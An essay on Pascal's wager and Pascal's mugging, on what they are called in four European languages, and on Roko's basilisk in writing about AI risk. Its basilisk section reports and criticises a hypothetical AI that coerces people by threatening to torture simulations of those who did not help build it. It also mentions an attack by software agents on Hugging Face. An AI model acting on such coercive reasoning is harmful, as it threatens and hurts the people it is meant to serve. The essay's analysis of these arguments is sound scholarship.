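# Pascal's wager in French, German, Spanish and Italian writing on AI risk

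## Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging as arguments

Pascal's wager is an argument for religious belief by the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662). Pascal held that one should live as a believer because the possible gain, eternal happiness, is infinite and the stake, one earthly life, is finite. Some commentators writing in French, German, Spanish and Italian compare this argument to warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) and to Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Discussions in English also draw on Pascal's mugging, a puzzle from 2007 in which a stranger makes an incredible promise or threat that is almost surely false but outweighs ordinary reasons because its stakes are vast, though finite. The wager and the mugging share some arithmetic but run into different difficulties, so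 it matters which one a commentator means.

### The fragment "Infini rien"

Pascal left the wager in a bundle of unfinished notes, which his editors published in 1670 as the *Pensées*. The passage, headed "Infini rien" ("Infinite, nothing"), fills two sheets of paper with crossings-out and afterthoughts, which is partly why scholars still disagree about its steps. It is written as a conversation with an imagined opponent. *« Le Pari » mis à l'épreuve par les théories probabilistes* (Perrin, 2013), a history of how mathematicians have interpreted the wager, describes this opponent as a man of the world who is used to gambling and calculating his interests.

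In *Pensées*, Pascal starts by giving up on proof of God's existence: "Reason can decide nothing here." An imagined opponent replies that the sensible course, then, is not to bet. Pascal answers, "you must wager. It is not optional. You are embarked." A person lives either as though God exists or as though he does not, and someone who puts off the question is meanwhile living as though he does not.

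In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Alan Hájek finds four arguments that run together in the fragment. The first uses no probabilities. If God exists, the believer gains everything and the unbeliever ends in misery; if God does not exist, nothing changes for either. The believer's worst result is as good as the unbeliever's best, so belief is the obvious choice. The opponent immediately points out the flaw: "I may perhaps wager too much." A devout life means giving up pleasures, and if there is no God, the believer has given them up for nothing.

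Pascal therefore compares the stake with the prize. Suppose the chances are even and the stake is one life. With a prize of two lives, the gambler breaks even on average. With a prize of three, the average return is one and a half lives for each life staked, and refusing would be imprudent. Since the actual prize is an eternity of happy life, the case for betting is stronger still. The weak point is the assumption of an even chance, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". Two possible outcomes need not be equally likely. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but it doesn't win half the time.

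The fragment closes with another argument. Pascal promises that the believer will become honest, humble, generous and a sincere friend, and will be better off in this life whether or not there is another. If he is right, belief is no longer a gamble, and the argument depends entirely on whether devout people really do live better.

### The payoff table

Philosophers usually use "Pascal's wager" to mean the argument that comes between these, where Pascal notices that he does not need to assume an even chance that God exists. It relies on expected value, which is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek's version sets out the possible outcomes in a two-by-two table, where *p* is the probability that God exists and *a*, *b* and *c* are any finite numbers.

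| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Live as a believer | ∞ | *a* |
| Live as an unbeliever | *b* | *c* |

The expected values are:

- believer: *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *a* = ∞
- unbeliever: *p* × *b* + (1 − *p*) × *c* = a finite number

Any positive number multiplied by infinity is infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount does not change that. Someone who gives God one chance in a billion of existing therefore gets the same answer as someone who gives him one chance in two. If the prize were finite, the probability would matter. A one-in-a-million chance of a thousand happy lives is worth a thousandth of a life, which is less than the one life staked. Because the prize is infinite, Pascal does not have to argue about how likely God is, as long as the reader grants that the probability is above zero and not infinitely small.

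The argument doesn't apply to a strict atheist who sets *p* at exactly zero, since zero times infinity counts as zero here. Nor does it apply to a reader who takes Pascal at his word that reason can decide nothing, and so declines to name a probability at all. Many interpreters also replace *b* with minus infinity to represent hell, which makes the unbeliever's row worse but doesn't change the conclusion.

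### Three objections

Denis Diderot made the best-known objection to the wager in 1746, when he wrote that an imam could reason just as well this way. The many-gods objection, as it is called, is that rival gods with opposite demands would each justify a wager, so the argument favours none of them. *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* (Jackson and Rogers 2019) develops the objection by adding columns to the wager's decision table. If one column is a God who rewards Muslims and damns Christians, the expected values for the Christian and the Muslim both become infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The philosophers Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober suggested another possibility, that some undiscovered law of nature gives atheists eternal pleasure after death and believers eternal pain. With that column added, every row has the same undefined expected value. James Cargile proposed further gods, one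 for each real number, each of whom likes contemplating that number best.

The best reply is to use probability to choose between infinite prizes. Jackson and Rogers imagine two equally happy and endless heavens, one of which the chooser reaches with probability 0.999999 and the other with probability 0.000001. Nobody would be indifferent between them, although the standard arithmetic gives both an infinite value. If infinite prizes can be ranked in this way, a defender of Pascal can back the most likely god and ignore Cargile's. But this gives up much of the wager's appeal, because the reader must now weigh the evidence for one religion against another, which Pascal began by saying reason could not do. The reply also works better against gods invented by philosophers than against real rivals. Paul Saka points out that Pascal's contemporaries knew of Judaism, Islam, paganism and several sorts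 of Protestantism. Another remaining problem is the possibility of a god who punishes exactly those who wager for him, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* list as Michael Martin's "perverse master".

Antony Duff and Hájek raised a more technical problem. Suppose a man tosses a coin and takes up the religious life only if it lands heads. This halves his chance of an infinite reward, but half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as outright belief. The same is true of believing only if a die lands on six, and even of ignoring Pascal and eating a hamburger, since a person who does so still has some small chance of ending up a believer. On this objection, every action has the same infinite expected value, so the wager fails even for a reader who accepts all its premises.

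Bradley Monton answers that a man whose coin lands tails has the same reason to toss again, and will eventually get heads. A more direct repair, which Perrin describes, is Frederik Herzberg's 2011 version of the wager. It uses non-standard numbers, a system that contains infinitely large numbers but lets one calculate with them as with ordinary ones. Half of such a number is smaller than the whole, so outright belief is better than the coin toss. The drawback is that adding one to an infinite number now makes it larger, whereas Pascal wrote that a unit added to infinity adds nothing. That seems minor for anyone who cares more about the argument than about Pascal's theology, and Hájek has also offered several valid versions of the wager.

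Pascal has his own opponent raise the remaining difficulty. The opponent accepts the reasoning but protests that he is "so made that I cannot believe". People cannot adopt a belief just because it would benefit them. Pascal agrees, and tells him to copy those who were once in his position by acting as if he believed, taking holy water, having masses said, and quieting the passions that stand in the way. Belief will then follow by habit. Pascal writes, more bluntly than most translations, that the practice *vous abêtira*, literally "will make you a beast". On this reading the wager concerns conduct first and belief second, as Leibniz observed in 1678. A person may follow these practices for years and never come to believe. A defender can answer that God would reward the honest attempt, but William James suspected that God might turn away people who came to him by calculation. The payoff table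 cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what God is like.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, found that a version of the wager with finite stakes still poses a problem. In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, and each extra arrow makes the number far larger. For example, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, while 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) with that many levels.

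Yudkowsky had in mind Solomonoff induction, a rule for assigning probabilities that halves a hypothesis's probability for each additional binary digit in the shortest computer program that can express it. But a very short program can produce 3↑↑↑↑3, so the number of lives at stake grows far faster than the probability shrinks. Although a person would dismiss such a threat, Yudkowsky worried that an AI following the rule strictly would let it override everything else. He thought the many-gods objection defeated the original wager, because infinities are all the same size and cancel. He offered no solution for huge finite numbers, which cancel only if the probabilities on both sides match exactly. The slightest mismatch, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs every other consideration.

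In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the puzzle into a dialogue and replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun meets Pascal in a dark alley and offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal values the ten livres in it at one happy day. He puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can therefore expect 100 happy days on average in exchange for one, and he hands over his wallet.

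Pascal's mistake may be that he named one probability for any promise, however large. Earlier in the dialogue he had known better, and had trusted the mugger less as the offers rose. Growing doubt does not protect him, though, unless it grows fast enough. Suppose he cuts the probability to a tenth each time the mugger multiplies the promise by a hundred:

| Happy days promised | Probability of delivery | Expected days | Less the wallet |
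|---|---|---|---|
| 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 quadrillion | 1 in 100 quadrillion | 10 | 9 |
| 100,000 quadrillion | 1 in 1,000 quadrillion | 100 | 99 |
| 10 million quadrillion | 1 in 10,000 quadrillion | 1,000 | 999 |

The deal looks better at every step even though Pascal grows more sceptical. If he had divided the probability by 100 each time, every row would have come to one expected day, and the mugger would have gained nothing by raising his offer.

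The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had used this kind of reasoning against the wager itself in the early nineteenth century. He observed that readers of Pascal have only the word of witnesses for the promise of eternal happiness, and that those witnesses have an interest in promising as much as possible. In his model, as Perrin sets it out, an urn holds N numbered balls, each number stands for that many happy lives, and a witness reports that the highest number has been drawn. If the witness is truthful nine times in ten, and a lying witness picks the highest number half the time, the probability that the report is true is 18/(N + 17). Multiplying this by N gives an expected gain that never rises above 18 lives, however large N becomes, so the promise no longer has infinite expected value. The nine in ten and the one half are guesses about psychology, as Laplace knew, but the general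 point holds with other figures. When a witness has an interest in exaggerating, the size of the promise is itself a reason to doubt it.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, doubt that Pascal can escape just by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. They continue Bostrom's dialogue and let Pascal lower his probability in proportion to the size of the promise, so that no single offer is worth even a millionth of a day. The mugger then produces a boss, who will back any promise of *x* days with 2ˣ more muggers silently promising the same. The expected value, summed over every promise the mugger might make, then grows without limit. Pascal can make his probabilities fall faster, but his only reason for doing so is that he does not want to pay.

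Hiller and Hasan respond to the mugging by reviving the many-gods objection as "many muggers". Another stranger might reward Pascal for refusing the mugger. Pascal has no grounds for thinking this less likely than the mugger keeping his word, so the two remote prospects cancel. Hiller and Hasan do not think all small probabilities cancel in this way. A car journey has a tiny chance of worsening the climate and a smaller one of improving it, and because those chances are unequal, the driver should count them. Their reply is convincing against a mugger with no evidence for his story, but less so against Yudkowsky's machine, which would compute some difference between the two prospects, however slight, and act on it.

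No cleaner decision rule seems to be available either. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features. It may recommend giving up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormous. It may recommend passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

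### Where the two arguments part

Pascal's wager needs an infinite prize, but Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite". With an infinite prize, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has the same expected value as wagering outright. This objection to the wager does not apply to the mugging, where a half chance of accepting the offer is worth half as much as accepting it. Because the mugger's offer is finite, critics also cannot dismiss it by rejecting infinite values, as some do with the wager.

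The two arguments also put the person choosing in different positions. Pascal's reader has to bet one way or the other, and the bet consists of a whole way of living. The mugger demands money from his victim, sets the terms, keeps the money and can raise his offer whenever the victim hesitates. His self-interest is a reason to disbelieve him, but Laplace thought the same of the Church's witnesses, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks.

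Pascal wanted his readers to accept his conclusion and go to mass. With Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect readers to reject the conclusion that they should pay the mugger, and to ask what is wrong with the decision rule that leads to it. Hiller and Hasan reply that the rule is sound but that people apply it to too few possibilities. Both sides use the mugging to test the rule, not to persuade anyone to pay.

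Pascal's wager works whether the probability is one in two or one in a billion, but Pascal's mugging requires a tiny probability. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, warns that people sometimes misapply the term to any case with very high stakes, however likely the outcome.

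## What the wager and the mugging are called in four languages

French, German, Spanish and Italian all have an established name for Pascal's wager. The only translation of "Pascal's mugging" that turned up is a French one, in the abstract of an English-language article.

| Language | Usual name for the wager | Variants | Name for the mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | *pari de Pascal* | *pari pascalien*, *le Pari* | *braquage de Pascal* |
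| German | *Pascalsche Wette* | *pascalsche Wette*, *Pascals Wette* | none found |
| Spanish | *apuesta de Pascal* | none found | none found |
| Italian | *scommessa di Pascal* | *scommessa pascaliana*, *pari pascaliano* | none found |

### Names for the wager

In French a *pari* is any bet, but a scholar can write "le Pari" with a capital letter and expect readers to know it means Pascal's. Writers addressing a general audience use the full name, "le pari de Pascal", and usually explain it. *Et si on appliquait le pari de Pascal à l'écologie ?* (Derrac, 2019), a blog post that proposes using the wager to think about ecology, begins with the age of Louis XIV and the calculating machine Pascal invented at nineteen to help his father collect taxes. The post then explains the argument in a few lines, describing heaven as the "jackpot" and the believer as having little to lose.

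German writers use either an adjective or a genitive, apparently with no difference in meaning. All the German forms in the table occur in *Praktischer Glaube an Gott* (Pasternack 2024), a lecture by an American Kant scholar that Georg Sans translated for the magazine of the Catholic Academy in Bavaria. Sans translates the many-gods objection as *Einwand der vielen Götter* and calls the wager a *Klugheitsargument*, an argument from prudence.

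The Spanish name, *apuesta de Pascal*, uses the ordinary word for a bet. The name given here comes from general usage, without an example from a Spanish text.

Italian is unusual among the four languages because scholars writing in it sometimes keep the French word. Pagani (2020), in *A Reading of Pascal's Pari*, an article in Italian despite its title, mostly calls the argument "il pari" or "pari pascaliano" and keeps *scommessa* for the act of betting, though "scommessa pascaliana" also appears. But *pari* already means "even" or "equal" in Italian, and Pagani explains the French term as a bet in which the chances of winning and losing are "alla pari", or equal. French *parier* does come from the Latin for "equal", but a modern French *pari* can be at any odds. Hacking found the even chance in Pascal's reasoning monstrous, and the best-known version of the argument does not assume it.

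The name is also imprecise in every language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the English one "somewhat misleading" because it belongs to only one of the fragment's four arguments. The continental texts also differ in the argument they present. Derrac's summary, in which the believer has little to lose, is close to the argument that uses no probabilities. Pagani starts with a probability of one in two and later lowers it to a quarter. Pasternack requires only that it be above zero. A newspaper reader could take "pari de Pascal" or "Pascalsche Wette" to mean any of these.

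### "Il faut parier"

The phrases that commentators like to borrow come from Pascal's reply to an opponent who tries to avoid betting: "Oui, mais il faut parier. Cela n'est pas volontaire, vous êtes embarqué." The usual English translation is "you must wager. It is not optional. You are embarked."

The French *il faut* is impersonal, closer to "betting is necessary" than to an order, but in the English Pascal tells "you" to bet. Pagani's Italian, "scommettere bisogna", stays impersonal and stresses the betting by putting *scommettere* ("to bet") first. The English "optional" also loses the link between *volontaire* and *volonté* (will), which Pascal lists a few lines later among the things the player has to stake. The Italian keeps this link, since the bet does not depend on "vostro volere" and the player's stake includes "la vostra volontà".

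The Italian translation of *embarqué* loses the image of a ship. The French word means aboard a ship, and by extension caught up in an affair one can't easily leave. English "embarked" keeps the ship but sounds slightly foreign. Pagani translates the phrase as "ci siete impegnato", which means "you are committed to it". *Impegnare* also means to pledge or pawn, and Pagani uses it again three sentences later for the reason and will that the player puts into the game. The Italian therefore suggests that the reader has already been staked. Pagani prints the French in brackets beside his translation, and his commentary returns to the ship with "siamo imbarcati", which he glosses as "siamo in ballo". That idiom means roughly "we're in it now", and literally "we are in the dance". He also changes "you" to "we", which takes away some of the pressure Pascal was putting on his opponent.

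The verbs also differ, though less. Pascal uses both *parier* and *gager*. The latter is related to English "wager" and German *Wette*, and all three come from an old Germanic word for a pledge. His opponent's complaint, "je gage peut-être trop", is about the size of the stake. In Pagani's version this is "forse rischio troppo" (perhaps I am risking too much), which sounds more like a worry about the odds.

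No German or Spanish translation of these lines turned up, so the comparison stops at English and Italian.

### Translating "mugging"

The French name for Pascal's mugging, "Le braquage de Pascal", comes from the French abstract of an article by Hiller and Hasan, who respond to the puzzle by considering many muggers. The article is copyrighted by the Canadian Philosophical Association and has abstracts in English and French. The French abstract calls the many muggers "braqueurs multiples" and keeps "pari de Pascal" for the older wager.

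*Braquage* means a hold-up, from *braquer*, to point a weapon. A hold-up is a more serious crime than a mugging, and the word is an awkward fit for Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging*, which starts with a robber who has left his gun behind. But the French term keeps the important element, a criminal with a demand, and nobody could confuse it with the *pari*. One abstract from Canada can't establish whether anyone in France uses the expression.

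The obvious dictionary words for "mugging" are *Überfall* in German, *atraco* in Spanish and *rapina* in Italian. A short search, with two attempts each in German and Spanish and one in Italian, found no text that applies these words to the puzzle or that keeps the English "Pascal's mugging" in a German, Spanish or Italian sentence. A translation may well exist in a forum thread or a translated book, so it is safer to say only that the term has no well-known equivalent in these languages.

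### What a writer can do with only the wager

A writer who compares a warning to Pascal's wager reminds readers of religion, and so suggests that the people giving the warning have faith where they ought to have evidence. The comparison usually reminds readers of school as well. Derrac introduces Pascal much as a teacher would, with his dates, an invention and his defence of Catholicism.

It can also suggest that their faith is not quite honest. Pasternack recalls that Kant's example of an inner lie was a man who professes belief in a future judge of the world, just in case, to win his favour by pretence. Pasternack thinks this is unfair to Pascal, who wanted the bettor to become sincerely religious. But people have long suspected that wagerers believe whatever benefits them, and a commentator can evoke that suspicion without stating it.

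"Mugging" is a different accusation because it implies a mugger, somebody who profits from the fear. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger has read up on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects) and uses that research to rob a descendant of Pascal's who maximises expected value. The fault is in the victim's arithmetic, not in any religious faith. Speyer says in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* that people generally regard the mugging as a fundamental problem for the whole idea of expected utility. Someone proud of calculating carefully will find that harder to dismiss than a comparison with churchgoers.

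Without the image of a mugger, a critic who thinks somebody is profiting from AI fears has to say so separately. Noyon (2026), in *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, does this by citing the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, which says that claims of imminent general AI sustain investment. Noyon separately compares AI risk to religion, but without using Pascal. Bad actors using AI as a tool remind him of polytheism, whose gods mix and bargain with humans. A superintelligence that decides to wipe out humanity is more like monotheism, where people can only pray. He has no single phrase that connects the religious comparison with the point about money, as "mugging" nearly would.

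The wager has the advantage over the mugging that a writer can recommend it. Derrac proposes it as a way to think about ecology, and "vous êtes embarqué" would suit someone arguing that no one can sit out a shared danger.

Researchers also need a different defence against each label. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at one in ten can answer "mugging" by saying that this is not a tiny probability. That reply is weaker against "wager", since Pascal himself began with even odds. A better reply there is that the stakes, though enormous, are finite, and that evidence bears on the question.

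### Which readers get which word

The word "wager" also appears in English writing for the general public, so the choice between "wager" and "mugging" does not neatly separate European commentators from English speakers. In April 2026 the writer Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), described in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* a panel in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner for his work on deep learning. Bengio had insisted several times that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it irresponsible not to take precautions. This struck Doctorow as "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager", and he quoted an encyclopedia definition that mentions heaven and hell. By his own account, though, Bengio was "very certain" that such AI was coming, so his position is very different from that of a believer who acts on a tiny chance, and even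 more different from that of a mugger's victim. Like Noyon, Doctorow makes the charge about money separately, when he calls talk of intelligent AI "at worst a cynical marketing ploy".

Techdirt, a technology news site, used the comparison as a joke. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) has the line "from the Pascal's-AI-wager dept" under its headline and a "pascal's wager" tag. The editors evidently expected readers to understand the reference. The article opens with past incidents, including an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by about 700 software agents. Such incidents give people some basis for estimating risk, whereas Pascal addressed readers who had none. An earlier example, Leben's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, published in the magazine Philosophy Now in 2020, introduces the risks of general AI through a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider.

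Specialists use the term "mugging." Speyer began an address at a Secular Solstice, a midwinter celebration with roots in the rationalist community, with "Most of you have heard of Pascal's Mugging." An English question-and-answer page, *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?*, treats the comparison as an objection that newcomers will raise. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, complains that people apply the label too readily. He points out that societies routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, and that most people working on AI safety think the danger is far more likely than the mugger's threat. The argument dates back to at least 2015, when Robert Wiblin wrote a piece about calling AI safety research a mugging, which the forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* cites.

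Specialists also use "wager" for the mugging. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, which appeared on the same forum and on its author's newsletter, begins with God and hell, then extends the word to someone with a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the future. Those stakes are vast but finite, so by the definitions this is a mugging. The objections are familiar too: people reason badly about such numbers, and anyone who counts them must also count every other freak possibility, such as delaying a stranger's journey home and so causing the conception of a genius. The essay uses "wager" for both arguments in English, although many of its readers know both terms. On LessWrong, a rationalist forum, *Rosko's Wager* uses the word for the gamble of building a superintelligence. Its author asked GPT-4 in May 2023 whether that would be a risk worth taking.

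The choice of word depends more on the audience than on the language. The English pieces for general readers all use "wager", while specialists use both words. This sample is small, and most of the texts turned up in searches for the words themselves, so they can show that a usage exists but not how common it is. The evidence from the continental languages is weaker still. Searches that paired the wager with AI covered French and German but not Spanish or Italian, and the lack of a translation for "mugging" doesn't prove that European commentators prefer the wager, since they may never have come across the alternative.

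## Roko's basilisk described as a wager on God

On 23 July 2010 a user called Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had started the year before. Readers later named its argument Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because merely reading it was supposed to endanger the reader. Many people have since described it as Pascal's wager with an AI in place of God, although Roko was arguing for something else.

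### What Roko posted, and why Yudkowsky removed it

Roko imagined a benevolent AI that would follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for a goal based on what people really want, with room for moral progress. About 150,000 people die every day, so each day without such an AI means deaths it could have prevented. Roko suggested that the AI might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of this punishment would make people give more, and the AI would arrive sooner. In what Roko called "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian", people who had ignored the subject would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty", while perhaps the less generous half of the donors would live in hell.

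He also offered donors a way out. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen happens in some branch of reality. A donor who buys a lottery ticket, resolved to give the winnings to AI research, therefore wins in some branch and has kept his side of the bargain. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article by critics of the forum, somebody asked Roko whether he was actually doing this, and he answered "sure".

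Roko's main conclusion was about how the AI should be designed. In the comments he proposed giving it a different goal, one that could not lead it to threaten people who were trying to reduce risk. GreaterWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, a copy of LessWrong's wiki entry, summarizes his position as an argument against ever building the AI he described. His post therefore has a similar purpose to Pascal's mugging, since both are meant to show that a system is flawed because it produces an unacceptable conclusion.

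Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and within four hours had deleted the post and its comments. Roko had mentioned that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, was having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky did not want more people to have them. He also argued that a distant blackmailer could have a motive to carry out its threat only if someone thought about it in enough detail. His ban on the topic lasted until October 2015. In 2014 he wrote on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's version, but had feared that some unknown variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. He also called the deletion "a huge mistake".

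Because of the ban, RationalWiki became the main source on the affair for several years. Its editors introduced the basilisk as resembling "a futurist version of Pascal's wager", an argument for supporting the development of AI. According to LessWrong, they had misread an attack on Yudkowsky's programme as an argument for it. The ban probably helped the mistake last, since the people who could have corrected it were not allowed to discuss the subject on their own forum.

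### From a prediction to a payoff table

An ordinary blackmailer delivers a threat. Roko's AI cannot, because it doesn't exist yet, so the threat has to work through its victims' predictions. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A benevolent superintelligence will probably exist one day.
2. The sooner it exists, the more people it can save, so it would want people in the past to have hurried.
3. It cannot act on the past, but people in the past can predict what it will do. If they expect punishment for not helping, some of them will help.
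4. It therefore has a reason to be the kind of AI that punishes people who did not help.
5. If those people have died, it can punish simulations of them, and they ought to fear this as they would fear their own pain.
6. Only someone who has thought about the argument can make the prediction, so the threat is aimed only at such people.

The part about simulations depends on an unusual view of personal identity, since a reader who regards the simulation as somebody else has no selfish reason to worry about it. An accurate simulation would also need a vast amount of information about the dead person, most of which is lost. Neither objection applies to a reader who is still alive when the AI arrives.

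The table below compares the basilisk with Pascal's wager. Helping is worth −*h*, the punishment is worth −*T*, and zero is the value of life as it would have gone anyway. These values leave out the benefits of the AI that everyone would share.

| | God exists | God does not exist | The AI is built | The AI is never built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does what is asked | ∞ | *a* | −*h* | −*h* |
| Knows, but declines | *b* | *c* | −*T* | 0 |
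| Has never heard of it | not covered | not covered | 0 | 0 |

Pascal offers an infinite prize, while Roko's AI at most leaves the helper alone. Its punishment is terrible but finite, so the probability matters. If *p* is the probability that the AI will be built and will punish as described, *T* is how bad the punishment is, and *h* is the cost of helping, then helping is worthwhile only when *p* × *T* is greater than *h*. Roko later wrote that he wished he had never learned of these ideas, and put the odds of harm at about one in 500. At those odds, the punishment has to be more than 500 times as bad as the cost of helping. That cost is a person's entire disposable income, because the AI he imagined would punish anyone who gave less.

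One in 500 is larger than the minute probability that Pascal's mugging requires, but the original thread also contained that kind of reasoning. When somebody objected that even one in a billion was too high a probability for such an AI, the reply was that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. Multiplying the two gives an expected 10⁴¹ lives, a number so large that the argument would work with almost any probability.

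### Retellings in other languages

Roko's basilisk is called *basilic de Roko* in French, *Rokos Basilisk* in German, *basilisco de Roko* in Spanish and *basilisco di Roko* in Italian. A brief search found only one text in these languages that compares it with Pascal's wager, and that text appears to be a machine translation. The search did not cover German, Spanish or Italian newspapers, so there may well be others.

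The one example is *Desempacando el miedo a un dios AI*, on the American technology site HackerNoon. The title copies the English "unpacking" and keeps the English abbreviation "AI" where Spanish has "IA". The article presents the comparison with Pascal's wager as one that other people often make, but the sentence breaks off at a comma, and the missing words, "la apuesta de Pascal", appear several lines later next to an unrelated heading. The article argues that the basilisk works through fear and could push people into harmful or self-destructive behaviour. This is a loose reading of Pascal, whose argument needs only the prize of heaven and works without hell.

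Two more texts show how the story has spread. Jorajuría, a columnist for the Spanish-language cryptocurrency site CriptoNoticias, retells it to give Bitcoin a leading part. In his version, the AI punishes people who do not do its will ("su voluntad"), a phrase that may remind Spanish speakers of the Lord's Prayer. He wonders whether the AI could travel through time to punish them, and he leaves out the simulations and the donors. *What is Roko's Basilisk?*, an English-language article on BedeutungOnline, a German site that explains words, uses the German spelling of the name and German quotation marks.

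The comparison was available in English before the basilisk. In Greg Egan's 2008 story "Crystal Nights", a character jokes that the modern form of Pascal's wager is to flatter transhumanists in case one of them turns into God. After 2010 the comparison became a stock description of the basilisk. In 2018, when Grimes and Elon Musk had made the basilisk celebrity news, Ward called it a variation on the wager in The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*. World of Weird Things' *Why Peter Thiel embraced Roko's basilisk* (2025) calls it "the Pascal's Wager of Singularitarianism" and suggests it as a possible reason the investor Peter Thiel warns of doom while backing AI. The comparison isn't always meant as mockery. Horn, a Catholic apologist who thinks most critics misunderstand Pascal, calls the basilisk "another kind of Pascal's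 wager" in *Pascal's Wager and Roko's Basilisk*.

A French or Italian writer who looked up Roko's basilisk in English would therefore find it already compared to Pascal's wager. Only a text from before about 2012, or one with an argument missing from the English versions, could show that a European author had reached the comparison independently, and no such text has turned up.

### Singler and implicit religion

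The fullest scholarly treatment comes from the anthropologist Beth Singler. In *Don't read this post*, her abstract for a 2016 conference, she asked what the basilisk's likeness to theological arguments reveals about the people discussing it, and declined to judge whether it is a good argument. Singler (2018), in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, answers with the idea of implicit religion, meaning outwardly secular beliefs and practices that work as religion does.

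Singler's case is that the basilisk owes a debt to older religious arguments, that it caused real anxiety on LessWrong, and that people there expected the Singularity, the arrival of superintelligence, to be a being with intentions of its own, which might judge them. This interests Singler because the forum's members wanted to perfect human reason and treated religion as its opposite, and some of them spoke scornfully of "Goddists". She reports that some people dismissed the basilisk by calling it a reworking of Pascal's wager. On her approach, that dismissal is part of the evidence, because it is one way a secular community distinguishes what it counts as religious.

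In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers and former readers, 1,275 people (79.4%) said they had felt no anxiety about the basilisk, 142 (8.8%) said they had, and 189 (11.8%) said they had, but only because they worried about everything. Respondents were self-selected, so the true proportions could be quite different. A few people did take such threats seriously. The Wikipedia article *Roko's basilisk* quotes Ziz LaSota, leader of the group known as the Zizians, who came to expect torture "until the end of the universe" by a coalition of unfriendly AIs.

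These figures fit Singler's wider claim better than a claim about the basilisk itself. Most of the forum's users did not live in fear of the basilisk, and a belief that so few people hold is hard to call a religion. Far more of them expected a superintelligence to save or destroy everyone one day, and that expectation could function as a religion even for people who thought Roko's idea was nonsense. Singler's approach leaves open whether the expectation is correct.

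### Where the likeness breaks down

Pascal told his reader that he was already embarked and had to wager, whereas Roko's reader is safe until he reads the post. A believer in the basilisk who cares about other people should therefore keep quiet, which *Roko's Wager* (2022), a short story by Ben Roth in Sci Phi Journal, calls "a kind of reverse-evangelism". Christianity offers a parallel outside the wager, since some theologians have held that God will spare people who never heard the gospel, or give them another chance, while those who heard and rejected it go to hell.

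Whether God exists also does not depend on how many people wager, whereas Roko's AI will exist only if people build it. If everyone who heard of it refused to work on it, and nobody built it for any other reason, *p* would be zero and they would all be better off than if they had helped. As in a bank run, the fear becomes justified only if enough people share it. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had expected a design to torture people who had not helped, "I would just build a different AI instead". Even if frightened readers refused to help, somebody might still build a superintelligence for money or out of curiosity. The science fiction writer Charles Stross doubts that those readers would bear much blame even then. If the final AI emerges from a long series of self-improving programs, he argues, punishing them would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother.

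LessWrong's commenters objected most strongly that the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone. By the time it exists, people will already have helped or not, so torture would only waste resources. Under causal decision theory, the standard view among philosophers who work on such questions, acts are chosen for their effects, and no act can affect the past. The objection does not apply to Pascal's God, because he does not reward believers in order to bring himself into existence.

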